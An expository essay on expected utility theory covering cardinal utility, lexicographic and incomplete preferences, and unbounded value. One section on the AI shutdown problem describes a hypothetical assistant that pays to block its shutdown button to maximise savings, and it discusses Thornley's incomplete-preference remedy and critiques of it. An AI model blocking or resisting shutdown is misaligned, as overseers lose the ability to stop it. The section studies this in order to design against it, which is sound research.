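The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities are numbers for predicting choices under uncertainty, and that we don't have to use them when talking about welfare. Weymark makes a version of the same objection. If we replace each person's utilities with their squares, the social score becomes a sum of the square roots of the new numbers, and he holds that the difference doesn't matter because "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

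Suppose two travellers both have the ranking above, and assume that their scales are comparable, which is a separate problem. Either both take the slow train, or one takes the fast train and the other stays at home. Their utilities sum to 1.6 in the first case and 1 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula favours the slow train for both. But suppose the slow journey is so dull that it brings a traveller only 0.4 of the way from the well-being of staying at home to that of taking the fast train. She ranks it level with a 0.8 chance of the fast train because she is cautious. Then the sums of well-being are 0.8 and 1, and a utilitarian would send one traveller by the fast train and leave the other at home.

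The philosopher John Broome replied that a ranking is only part of expected utility theory, because the theory also includes the operation of mixing lotteries. If mixing lotteries has to correspond to averaging their numbers, we can no longer replace those numbers with their squares. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that he and Sen had ignored this feature but denies that it gives a compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal, that is, as fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. He seems right, because if we do square the numbers, we can still represent mixing faithfully by taking roots, averaging, and squaring the result. Similarly, we add lengths when we lay two rods end to end, but we could have labelled rods with numbers that multiply instead. We use addition because it is convenient.

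Fleurbaey and Mongin have a stronger reply. They suppose a utilitarian already has numbers for everyone's well-being. These numbers match the order in which each person ranks outcomes, but may not match their preferences in any other way. They then ask whether she can extend her ranking of outcomes to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions.

In the example, the utilitarian can't use the well-being numbers (1, 0.4, 0) and satisfy both independence and the Pareto condition. With these numbers, she would rather send either traveller by the fast train and leave the other at home than put both on the slow train. Independence then requires her to prefer tossing a coin for the fast train to putting both on the slow one. But the toss gives each traveller only a 0.5 chance of the fast train, and each wants at least a 0.8 chance before giving up the slow one. Both therefore prefer the slow train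 to the toss, so the Pareto condition requires her to prefer it too.

The general proof runs as follows. Let wᵢ be person i's well-being and fᵢ(wᵢ) her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, with society's weight for her already included. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's extended ranking follows the sum of the fᵢ(wᵢ). On outcomes without risk it also follows the sum of the wᵢ, so for some increasing function f,

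f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = f₁(w₁) + … + fₙ(wₙ).

If people's well-being levels can vary independently over some range, and the functions are continuous, the only solutions are straight lines with a common slope. Well-being and utility then differ at most in their zero point and unit. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, but they don't show that the weights are equal.

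Someone who agrees with Sen can still reject the condition that a preference everyone shares must be respected. In the example, the coin toss gives each traveller an expected well-being of 0.5, compared with 0.4 on the slow train. A utilitarian could say that both travellers are too cautious for their own good and send one of them anyway. So she can keep a measure of well-being that is independent of their attitudes to risk, but only if she overrules a preference they both share.

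Greaves offers another defense of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, which doubts that the dispute is about anything definite. Suppose someone storing cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until somebody says whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume, because ordinary usage settles only which of two packages is bigger. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was like this before the 1940s. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning, much as physicists did after relativity, when "mass" turned out to fit two different quantities.

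Harsanyi's replies to Sen were less patient. He accused Sen of a "camouflage operation" for wanting to use these utilities to represent people's interests while refusing to call them welfare. Sen said that his welfare numbers came from introspection. Greaves answers that introspection can't give a word its meaning, since someone could also claim to detect by introspection whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg".

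The notion of well-being has some content apart from gambles. People can say that the second week of a holiday added much less than the first without having any gamble in mind. Such judgements are too rough to separate 0.8 from 0.64, which fits Greaves's view. But they might be precise enough to rule out 0.1, and then the ranking of lotteries could conflict with the judgement about well-being.

### What stays the same

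Whatever zero and unit we choose, ratios of utility differences come out the same. For the traveller, the step from no trip to the slow train, divided by the step from no trip to the fast train, is

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) = 0.8.

The ratio is 8/10 for both utilities (10, 8, 0) and (13, 11, 3). Replacing u by au + b leaves the ratio unchanged, because b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio.

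The ratio is also the slow train's threshold probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, define utility as this probability and work out what happens when the endpoints change. Suppose the railway adds a private compartment (D), and the traveller is indifferent between the fast train and an even chance of D or no trip. With D and C as endpoints, the fast train has utility 0.5 and the slow train 0.4. The slow train's threshold has halved because the prize in the gamble is better, but the ratio is still 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On the old scale, the compartment has utility 1/0.5 = 2.

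When we squared the scores, the ratio of differences changed from 0.8 to 0.64. The threshold did not change, because it is a point of indifference, and indifference is part of the ranking. We can therefore quote threshold probabilities under any scoring rule, and ratios of utility differences as long as each lottery's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores.

*Pinpointing Utility*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point in engineering terms. Saying that a day as a whale has a utility of 10.3 means nothing without a starting point and a unit. "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day" supplies both, with the unit being the difference that one sandwich makes to a normal day. Someone who says this is indifferent between a normal day with a sandwich and a 1/500 chance of the whale day, otherwise a normal day. It doesn't mean that she would trade the whale day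 for 500 sandwiches, which would make her ill. If she is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30 per cent chance of sunshine, then a sunny day is worth a 1/150 chance of the whale day, since 1/500 divided by 0.3 is 1/150. The post treats any other use of the numbers as a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data. For example, it is a type error to ask whether a utility is negative, because the answer depends on where the zero is placed.

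### Descriptions that need no scale

A commenter on *Pinpointing Utility* explains that "utility function" can mean a whole equivalence class of functions, where two functions are in the same class if one is a positive affine transformation of the other. This is a standard way to deal with partly arbitrary numbers in mathematics. In this sense, the traveller has exactly one utility function, and (1, 0.8, 0) and (10, 8, 0) are two ways to write it. We still have to pick a member of the class to do calculations.

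A geometric version picks the member by subtracting the average of the utilities from each of them, which fixes the zero, and then dividing by the length of the resulting vector, which fixes the unit. From (1, 0.8, 0) we get (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and then about (0.53, 0.27, −0.80). From (10, 8, 0) we get (4, 2, −6) and then the same three numbers. The result is the direction perpendicular to the edge of the half-plane in the last section. For three outcomes the possible directions form a circle, and for n outcomes a sphere of n − 2 dimensions. So a ranking of lotteries over three outcomes has one free parameter, and a ranking over ten outcomes has eight. Opposite points on the sphere represent reversed rankings. The ranking on which all lotteries tie has no direction, so it has to be treated separately.

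One can also avoid numbers for single outcomes and use a function of three outcomes that gives how many times better x is than y, measured from z:

M(x, y; z) = (u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z)).

The fast train is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as good as the slow one, measured from no trip. The function is undefined if y and z tie. It is also the same for a ranking and its reverse, because multiplying all the utilities by −1 leaves every ratio unchanged, so we need to add one strict preference to tell them apart.

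Knowing M for a few triples may not be enough to determine the ranking. With six outcomes, a ranking has four free parameters. If we know M for two triples that share no outcome, we know two of these parameters, but not where the second triple's zero lies on the first triple's scale or how large its unit is on that scale. Greaves uses a similar function of four outcomes, the ratio of one difference to another, to define what it is for a quantity to be cardinal.

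### A benchmark in place of utilities

*Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) replaces the utility function with a second lottery. Utilities that are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that increase from worse outcomes to better ones, have the form of a cumulative probability distribution. So there is a lottery V, called the benchmark, for which the utility of an outcome x is the chance that V gives something no better than x. A lottery's expected utility is then the chance that it does at least as well as V.

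For the traveller, V has to give no trip with probability 0, something no better than the slow train with probability 0.8, and something no better than the fast train with probability 1. It is therefore the slow train with probability 0.8 and the fast train with probability 0.2. Now take the lottery p = 0.5 A + 0.2 B + 0.3 C and let V be independent of it:

- If p gives the fast train, which has probability 0.5, it does at least as well as V whatever V gives.
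- If p gives the slow train, which has probability 0.2, it does at least as well only when V is also the slow train. That adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- If p gives no trip, it always does worse.

The total is 0.66, which is the expected utility of p with utilities (1, 0.8, 0). For q = 0.3 A + 0.5 B + 0.2 C, the chance is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70, so q is again better.

This explains why utility seems to be only an ordering when we compare outcomes but a measured quantity when we compare lotteries. To decide whether p has done at least as well as V on a given occasion, we need only the order of the outcomes. We get numbers when we ask how probable that is. Differences in utility are also probabilities. The difference between the slow train and the fast one is the probability that V is the fast train, 0.2, and the difference between no trip and the slow train is the probability that V is the slow train,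 0.8.

It is less clear what V might be in the traveller's life. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three readings and admit that none seems completely convincing, though they find them more illuminating than the usual explanations of cardinal utility.

V may be what she expects to get if she walks away from the choice. But V has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, which is higher than that of p, q or the slow train, so she seems to have good reason to walk away. Castagnoli and Li Calzi anticipate this objection and reply that walking away leads to choices without given probabilities, so it isn't one of the lotteries she is ranking. Their reply avoids a formal contradiction but doesn't explain why she would choose one of the lotteries instead of walking away.

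It is more natural to read V as an uncertain target. Suppose she is travelling to a meeting and doesn't know when it starts. With probability 0.8 the slow train will get her there in time, and with probability 0.2 only the fast one will. She wants to maximise her chance of being on time, and that chance is the expected utility. This reading fits goals that one either reaches or misses, but it fits less well if she simply finds the slow train tedious.

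Or V may be a standard of what someone in her position can fairly expect, learned from the kinds of gamble open to her. A poor person can play bingo but can't afford a casino with a high entrance fee, and a big win might change her standard.

For lotteries over money, the benchmark V offers an explanation of risk aversion. A cautious person's utility function is concave: it rises steeply at low amounts and then flattens. This means that low amounts are the most likely outcomes of V. Castagnoli and Li Calzi say that such a person believes in Murphy's Law, but she is pessimistic only about this hypothetical lottery and may be realistic about the real ones.

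The benchmark is partly conventional too. If we score p by its chance of doing strictly better than V, the right benchmark for the traveller is no trip with probability 0.8 and the slow train with probability 0.2. V also depends on which outcomes we include. When the railway adds the private compartment, V becomes the slow train with probability 0.4, the fast train with probability 0.1 and the compartment with probability 0.5, although the traveller still ranks the old lotteries the same way.

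Utility must also be bounded, since probabilities can't exceed 1. If a person values money in proportion to its amount, and the prizes have no upper limit, no probability distribution matches her utilities. Castagnoli and Li Calzi reply that any realistic set of prizes has a best and a worst prize, and that we can rescale utility between them. If prizes run from £0 to £1 million, her V is equally likely to be any amount in that range. They add that unbounded utility would allow lotteries with infinite expected utility, which she couldn't rank completely anyway.

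If V depends on the lottery, the lottery's score is still its chance of doing at least as well as V, but the benchmark model no longer matches expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that people may set a less demanding benchmark when the lottery is more attractive, and that this could explain choices like those in Allais's problem.

We can check this with the prizes of the last section. Suppose that in the first choice, where a million is nearly certain, a person's benchmark is €1 million with probability 0.95 and otherwise €5 million. The safe option then scores 0.95. The risky one scores 0.10 for the €5 million plus 0.89 × 0.95 for the €1 million, or about 0.946, so she takes the safe option. In the second choice, where she will probably get nothing, suppose the benchmark is €1 million with probability only 0.85. The safe option scores 0.11 × 0.85 = 0.0935 and the risky one 0.10,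 so she takes the risk. This is the usual pattern, and it violates independence. We had to choose the numbers with some care, though, and a model in which the benchmark can vary freely with the lottery would fit almost any behaviour.

### Ranking first or utility first?

If so many descriptions are equivalent, utility may be only a way of recording the ranking. *Pinpointing Utility* raises the worry that the concept is redundant, since gambles are the only means of finding a person's utilities and deciding about gambles is their only use. The post answers that her attitude to one gamble constrains her attitude to others, as with the sandwich, the sunshine and the whale. That is true, but the constraint comes from the axioms, and the traveller in the last section compared p and q without any utilities. The function adds a compact way to record the ranking. For ten outcomes, eight numbers and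 the names of the best and worst outcome are enough to reconstruct infinitely many comparisons.

On this view, utilities only record a person's preferences among lotteries, and the post accepts a consequence that many people will find strange. Suppose someone has good reasons, unconnected with risk, to value every year of her life equally. She is offered a gamble that doubles her remaining years with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills her. According to the post, her reasons have no bearing on her utilities, because giving equal utility to each year just means being willing to take such gambles.

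Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* explains what is unsatisfying about this. People usually take expected utility theory as advice to prefer the option with the higher expectation, given what they value and how likely it is. If we construct utilities from preferences, the theory instead becomes part of the definition of utility. When someone's choices don't match the calculation, she hasn't failed to follow her utilities, because the numbers in the calculation weren't her utilities.

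*Preference* shows that the advice to maximise expected utility still has content on the orthodox view. A person's preferences may violate the axioms, in which case the construction fails, so the advice becomes a demand to satisfy the axioms. The everyday meaning of the advice requires the further premise that the constructed function is her true utility function, which Sen in effect doubts.

Easwaran works in the opposite direction, starting with probabilities and with how much better some outcomes are than others, and deriving the preferences a person ought to have. His basic rule is dominance, which requires preferring an option that gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world. He adds rules about when two options are equally good. Under the most important of these, a trade-off rule, two options are equally good if the states where one is better have the same total probability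 as the states where the other is better, and the advantage is the same size in both.

To see how this yields an expectation, suppose the traveller's outcomes are worth 5 for the fast train, 4 for the slow one and 0 for no trip, where these numbers measure how good the outcomes are and not how she gambles. Divide the possible states into five equally likely ones. The slow train gives 4 in each. Now improve the outcome by 1 in one state and worsen it by 1 in another, and repeat:

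(4, 4, 4, 4, 4) → (5, 4, 4, 4, 3) → (5, 5, 4, 4, 2) → (5, 5, 5, 4, 1) → (5, 5, 5, 5, 0)

The trade-off rule implies that each option is as good as the one before it. The last option gives the fast train in four states out of five and no trip in the other, so the traveller should be indifferent between the slow train and a 0.8 chance of the fast one. Earlier sections took this indifference as given and derived the utilities from it, but here we derived it from the values.

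The derivation uses outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, perhaps slower and slower trains, that may not exist. Easwaran accepts this because his theory is about the preferences a person ought to have if she considered such options, even if she has no such preferences now. The derivation also relies heavily on the trade-off rule. A cautious person would reject the second step because she thinks losing 1 in the state where she already does worst matters more than gaining 1 in the state where she does best. Easwaran suggests that a modified version of the theory might accommodate her. He counts it as an advantage that one can change a single rule and keep the rest of the theory, whereas a new representation theorem has to start from new axioms.

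He doesn't rely on long-run averages, the more familiar argument for taking utility as basic. Over many independent choices, maximising expected utility very probably leads to a better total. But a good series can contain bad individual choices, and the total remains uncertain after any finite number of risky choices. The argument therefore requires a principle for weighing a likely gain against an unlikely disaster, which comes close to assuming expected utility itself.

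The two approaches also differ about unbounded utility. Standard representation theorems, at least on one reading and in slightly generalised forms, require utility to have an upper bound when probabilities can be arbitrarily small. Easwaran objects that they don't justify any particular bound. Starting from values, he can leave utility unbounded and still compare some options whose expected utilities are infinite or undefined, but the resulting ranking is incomplete and leaves some pairs of options unranked. He doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

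Choices among lotteries can't settle which side is right. One traveller might find the slow train 0.8 as good as the fast one and be neutral about risk, while another finds it only 0.4 as good but is cautious enough to have the same threshold. If they rank all lotteries alike, the orthodox theory gives no way to distinguish them, but if utility comes first, they differ in what they value even though they always make the same choices. The difference would matter to a guard who had to decide which of them got the last seat on the fast train and which took the slow one.

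## Rankings of lotteries that no utility function represents

Every ranking so far has had a utility function, but a person can also have a clear rule for comparing lotteries that no assignment of real numbers to outcomes reproduces. With finitely many outcomes, this happens exactly when the ranking violates one of the four axioms. With infinitely many, it can happen even if the ranking satisfies all four.

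### Survival before comfort

Suppose a very cautious traveller may get the fast train (A), the slow train (B) or a fatal crash (K). She prefers whichever of two lotteries has the lower chance of a crash, however small the difference. If the chances of a crash are equal, she prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the fast train. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

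She can compare any two lotteries, and her comparisons are transitive. She also satisfies independence, because mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one shrinks their differences in crash risk and speed by the same factor, so she ranks them the same way as before. But she violates continuity, because she won't accept any increase in crash risk in return for speed.

It follows that she has no utility function. If u(A) were greater than u(B), then (1−ε)u(A) + εu(K) would also be greater than u(B) for a small enough ε, and she would have to accept that risk for the sake of speed. In the last section, we could replace expected utilities with their squares and still rank every lottery correctly. Here no scoring rule works, even one that doesn't use averages. For each crash risk k below 1, the lottery that otherwise gives the fast train must score higher than the one that otherwise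 gives the slow train, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different values of k can't overlap, since every lottery with the smaller risk beats every lottery with the larger one. Each gap contains a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as values of k, which is impossible because the rationals are countable and the values of k are not.

In the triangle of lotteries over A, B and K, an arrow is improving if it lowers the chance of K, or if it keeps that chance the same and doesn't lower the chance of A. The improving arrows form a half-plane with half of its edge missing. The arrow (−1, 1 + 1/n, −1/n) swaps the fast train for the slow one and reduces the crash risk by 1/n, so it is improving for every n. As n grows, these arrows approach (−1, 1, 0), which swaps the fast train for the slow one without reducing the crash risk. That arrow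 isn't improving, so the set of improving arrows isn't closed.

We can represent the ranking by giving each outcome a list of numbers. Let A have (1, 1), B have (1, 0) and K have (0, 0), where the first number records survival and the second speed. A lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' lists, weighted by their probabilities. We compare two scores by their first entries, and by their second entries only if the first are equal. A slow train with a crash risk of 0.001 scores (0.999, 0). A fast train with a risk of 0.002 scores (0.998, 0.998), so it ranks lower. We have more freedom in choosing these lists than in choosing ordinary utilities. For example, we can add any fixed multiple of the first entry to the second in every list without changing the ranking, because the second entry matters only between lotteries whose first entries are equal.

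Lists of numbers can represent every ranking of this kind. If a total preorder satisfies independence, its improving arrows still lie within a half-space, unless all lotteries tie. The direction perpendicular to the half-space's edge gives the first number. Along the edge, the ranking is again a total preorder that satisfies independence, but with one dimension fewer, so we can repeat the step until every remaining arrow is a tie. With n outcomes, a list needs at most n − 1 numbers. Russell attributes the general theorem, which also covers infinitely many outcomes, to Hausner and Wendel (1952).

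The cautious traveller's ranking is probably stricter than what most people mean by putting safety first. Two journeys almost never carry exactly the same risk, so speed would hardly ever affect her choice. If the fast train were more dangerous by one part in a trillion, she would choose the slow one even if it took a week.

### Gaps in a ranking

The traveller we met earlier violates completeness because she can't compare the slow train with a gamble between the fast train and no trip (C) when the gamble's chance of the fast train is between 0.7 and 0.9. We can describe her preferences with two utility functions, u = (1, 0.9, 0) and v = (1, 0.7, 0). She considers one lottery at least as good as another when both functions give it at least as high an expected value.

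A 0.8 chance of the fast train scores 0.8 on both functions. The slow train scores 0.9 on u and 0.7 on v, so the functions give opposite rankings and she cannot compare the two options. She isn't indifferent between them, because then a 0.81 chance of the fast train would have to be better than the slow train, and the functions give opposite rankings for that pair as well.

She can still make many comparisons. Take the lotteries p = 0.5 A + 0.2 B + 0.3 C and q = 0.3 A + 0.5 B + 0.2 C. On u, p scores 0.68 and q scores 0.75. On v, p scores 0.64 and q scores 0.65. She prefers q because it scores higher on both. For each function, the arrows that improve the score fill a half-plane. She counts an arrow as improving only if it lies in both half-planes, and these arrows form a wedge narrower than 180 degrees. If neither an arrow nor its reverse lies in the wedge, she can't compare the two lotteries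 it connects.

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, such rankings have a single utility function that agrees with all the preferences a person does have. For this traveller, (1, 0.8, 0) is one such function. But it also ranks the pairs she leaves open, so we can't tell from it which pairs those are. In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok found when a set of utility functions describes a ranking completely, including the pairs it leaves open. With finitely many outcomes, the ranking has to be transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity that makes its wedge of improving arrows closed. Every closed wedge is an intersection of half-planes, each of which corresponds to a utility function.

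The set of utility functions is not quite unique. Adding (1, 0.8, 0) to the traveller's two functions leaves the ranking unchanged, because it is their average and so ranks one lottery above another whenever both of them do. Leonetti (2022) proves in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* that two sets describe the same ranking exactly when they generate the same closed cone through positive multiples, sums and added constants.

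Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had left open whether a set of utility functions always exists when there are infinitely many outcomes but each lottery involves only finitely many of them. Leonetti shows that one always exists if the outcomes can be listed one by one, and that every larger set of outcomes has a ranking for which none exists. The continuity condition in these theorems requires that if pₙ is at least as good as qₙ for every n, the same holds for the lotteries that the two sequences approach. In this setting, a convergent sequence of lotteries uses only finitely many outcomes altogether, so the condition restricts a ranking on only one finite set of outcomes at a time. When there are too many outcomes to list, a ranking can satisfy the condition, and so have a set of utility functions for each finite set of outcomes, without having one set that works for all of them.

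Leonetti proves that any relation that satisfies independence and counts each lottery as at least as good as itself can be represented by a family of sets of utility functions, even if the relation is not transitive or continuous. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every set in the family contains at least one function that gives it at least as high an expected utility. For example, suppose the family consists of the three possible pairs of three utility functions. Every pair contains a function that ranks the first lottery at least as high exactly when at least two of the three functions do, so the rule is majority voting, which can produce cycles.

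### Not knowing which is better

In the two-function model, the gap may remain however much a person learns about her options. A gap can also exist because she is still learning about them. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, builds a theory for this second kind of gap. In that theory, a statement about preference counts as true only if some observation could confirm it.

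Let x be the chance that the fast train runs, and suppose a traveller can measure x only to within an interval, though she can make the interval as narrow as she likes. She prefers the gamble x A + (1−x) C to the slow train if x is above 0.8, and the slow train if x is below 0.8. If x is 0.83, she can narrow the interval to between 0.81 and 0.85, which confirms that the gamble is better. If x is exactly 0.8, every interval she measures includes values for which the gamble is better and values for which it is worse, so she can never confirm either preference. She cannot confirm indifference either, because that requires an interval with no values at which she strictly prefers one option. But she can confirm at once that she is indifferent between two identical slow tickets from different windows.

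At x = 0.8, then, she can assert neither that the gamble is better nor that it isn't. This violates the law of the excluded middle, by which every statement or its negation is true, so Prasad uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that law. If a person has no strict preferences, ordinary logic implies that she is indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility function represents her. In Prasad's setting she may instead be unable to compare any of them yet, and then the usual axioms of the expected utility theorem don't guarantee that utilities exist.

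Prasad repairs the theorem with a condition called minimal comparability. It requires that, near every possible state of her knowledge, she either prefers some lottery to another or is indifferent between all of them. Utilities then exist near each state, and a slightly stronger condition lets us join them into one function. A lottery's expected utility is then a continuous function of x rather than a single number. Two such functions may cross, as x and 0.8 do here, and the lotteries are not comparable at the crossing. If we assume the law of excluded middle again, these gaps disappear and we recover something close to the classical theorem.

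The two models lead to different advice. If a traveller can't compare two tickets because she hasn't looked up the cancellation figures, she should look them up. If her gap is like the one between 0.7 and 0.9, the figures won't help. An observer who sees only her choices may be unable to tell either gap from indifference or carelessness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who must choose between options she can't compare will look less than fully rational to a machine that learns from her choices, since she may choose differently the next time.

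### An agent designed not to compare

Some researchers want to build artificial agents with deliberate gaps in their rankings. The philosopher Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He has proved that, under fairly standard assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. An agent with a complete ranking can avoid both only if it ranks the two prospects exactly equal, and the slightest improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

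A gap is more robust, because a small improvement to one option doesn't create a preference. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible course of the agent's operation up to its shutdown. For example, an assistant that saves money for its user would prefer saving £100 over two days to saving £99 over two days. But it would have no preference between saving £10 before being shut down after one day and saving £100, or £1 million, before being shut down after two. We can represent these preferences with a set of utility functions. The set contains a function that counts the money saved, and every function formed from it by adding a constant, positive or negative, to the utility of all two-day trajectories. Whatever the amounts saved, some of these functions assign higher utility to the longer trajectory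 and others to the shorter one.

This does not yet cover actions that change the chance of a shutdown. Suppose that if the assistant leaves the button alone, it has an even chance of stopping after one day with £10 saved or after two days with £100. For £1 it can block the button, which reduces the chance of an early stop to 0.1 and changes the amounts to £9 and £99. An agent that maximises expected savings blocks the button, because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 is more than 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55. The functions in the set rank the two actions differently, because the actions give different chances of a second day. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions, under which the agent ignores those chances and compares the results for each length separately. Leaving the button alone saves £1 more whether the assistant stops after one day or two, so the assistant leaves it alone.

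In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail for tax evasion, you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail. Similarly, the agent ignores that it can affect how long it operates, even when operating for longer would be useful and harmless. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three. An ordinary agent presses the button if it can reach more coins that way. An agent with no preference about length chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers.

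The agent can score perfectly on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness because the measure compares the coins it collects with the best possible total for the length it happened to get. Thorstad notes that they know this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The drawback follows from the design, because a ranking with no preferences between lengths can't distinguish prolonging a task by blocking a shutdown from prolonging it by recharging a battery. Thorstad also doubts that it is necessary. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about harm could take that into account, but the proposal is meant for agents that might not care about harm.

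Another objection is that the gaps may not last. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post by critics of the proposal, argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in ways that complete them. For example, the traveller with the functions u and v might face one of two situations, each with probability 0.5. In one she holds a slow ticket and may swap it for a 0.88 chance of the fast train. In the other she holds a 0.72 chance of the fast train and may swap it for a slow ticket. She has no preference about either swap, so she might keep what she has in both, which gives her an even chance of the slow train or the 0.72 gamble. Committing in advance to swap in both would give her an even chance of the slow train or the 0.88 gamble, which both of her functions rank higher. With this commitment, she behaves as if she had a threshold somewhere between 0.72 and 0.88, so her gap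 has shrunk. For an agent with a shutdown button, the corresponding commitment would be to prolong its operation in some situations and cut it short in others.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes a related claim by John Wentworth and David Lorell, that such agents will follow a plan even when a better one is available. It presents theorems according to which they don't have to. The traveller can avoid the worse plan by choosing the better one in advance and sticking to it. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the worry about the design remains, because sticking to the better plan makes her act as if her gap were smaller.

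Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ranking for the same problem. They show that if the value of obeying a shutdown instruction is added to the value of the task, a valuable enough task outweighs the instruction. So they give the instruction absolute priority and use the task's value only to choose between actions that respect the instruction equally. Unlike an agent without preferences about length, their robot can still value a longer run when nobody has asked it to stop. But if its actions affect the probability that it will obey, it has the cautious traveller's problem and would sacrifice any amount of useful work to raise that probability very slightly.

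### Infinitely many outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms mention only mixtures of two lotteries. We can build any lottery with finitely many outcomes by repeating such mixtures, but never one with infinitely many. Suppose a train has infinitely many seats, and a machine assigns seat 1 with probability 1/2, seat 2 with 1/4, seat 3 with 1/8, and so on. A passenger can be indifferent between all the seats and still strictly prefer the machine's lottery to any particular seat without violating any of the four axioms.

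*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* proves this with a construction that treats lotteries as vectors. It uses a basis, which is a set of independent vectors whose finite weighted sums produce all the others. The random seat is not a combination of finitely many seats, so we can choose a basis that contains it along with every seat. We can then give the basis vectors any values, such as 0 for each seat and 1 for the random seat, and extend these values to all other lotteries by taking weighted sums. A finite mixture then gets the weighted average of its ingredients' values, so ranking lotteries by these values satisfies the axioms. The construction needs the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees the basis exists but does not specify it.

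The passenger's preference seems absurd, and we could rule it out by requiring people to maximise expected utility for infinite lotteries as well. But then utility must be bounded. If it were unbounded, there would be outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. A lottery that gives them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would have no finite expected utility, since each outcome adds at least 1 to the sum. This is a version of the St Petersburg paradox.

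It may look as if the trouble comes from insisting on real numbers, so that someone who works only with the ranking could avoid it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that this is not so. His result assumes no utility function, and the relation "better than" in it need not even be complete or transitive. It has only three properties:

- Antisymmetry: no two lotteries are each better than the other.
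- Unbounded value: there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, such that an even chance of x₁ or x₀ is better than x₀, an even chance of x₂ or x₀ is better than x₁, an even chance of x₃ or x₀ is better than x₂, and so on without end.
- Dominance: if we replace every part of a mixture with something better, the new mixture is better than the old one, even if the mixture has infinitely many parts.

Someone who values years of life in proportion to their number has the second property. For her, x₀ could be immediate death, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ could be 3, 9 and 27 more years, since half of each number is greater than the number before it.

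Now consider the lottery L that gives x₀ with probability 1/2, x₁ with probability 1/4, x₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. By unbounded value, we can replace each of its outcomes with something better:

| Probability in L | Outcome | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | x₀ | ½ x₀ + ½ x₁ |
| 1/4 | x₁ | ½ x₀ + ½ x₂ |
| 1/8 | x₂ | ½ x₀ + ½ x₃ |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, the result is better than L. Its probability of x₀ is 1/2, since every replacement gives x₀ half the time. Its probability of x₁ is 1/4, half of the first row's probability, its probability of x₂ is 1/8, half of the second row's, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in L, so L is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

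### What defenders of unbounded value give up

People who want to keep unbounded value usually reject dominance for infinite mixtures but keep it for finite ones. They may say, for instance, that infinitely good lotteries such as L cannot be compared with each other. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, because someone who already faces an infinitely good lottery would then have no reason to want every possible result to be a little better, or all the good results to be twice as likely.

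If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, even a much weaker form of dominance must be given up. It requires only that a mixture be better than a fixed outcome if every part of the mixture is better, and worse if every part is worse. Suppose a person may gain 1 good day, lose 3, gain 9, lose 27, and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on, and that she ranks lotteries with only two possible results by the expected number of days. Group the results in pairs, starting with the first. In the first pair, gaining 1 day is twice as likely as losing 3, so the average is a loss of a third of a day. The next pair has an average loss of 3 days, and every later pair is also worse than no change, so the whole lottery is worse than no change. Now set aside the first result, which is a gain, and pair up the rest. Losing 3 days is twice as likely as gaining 9, so the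 average is a gain of 1 day, and every later pair is also a gain. The same lottery is therefore also better than no change.

The usual argument for the principle that reasons from a lottery's possible results to the lottery itself doesn't depend on how many results there are. Russell quotes Savage's example of a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the election and also if the Democrat won, and concludes that he should buy it now. The argument seems just as good with infinitely many candidates. This is a reason to doubt that the principle was meant only for finite lotteries and needs adjusting for infinite ones such as L, which is better than each of its possible results.

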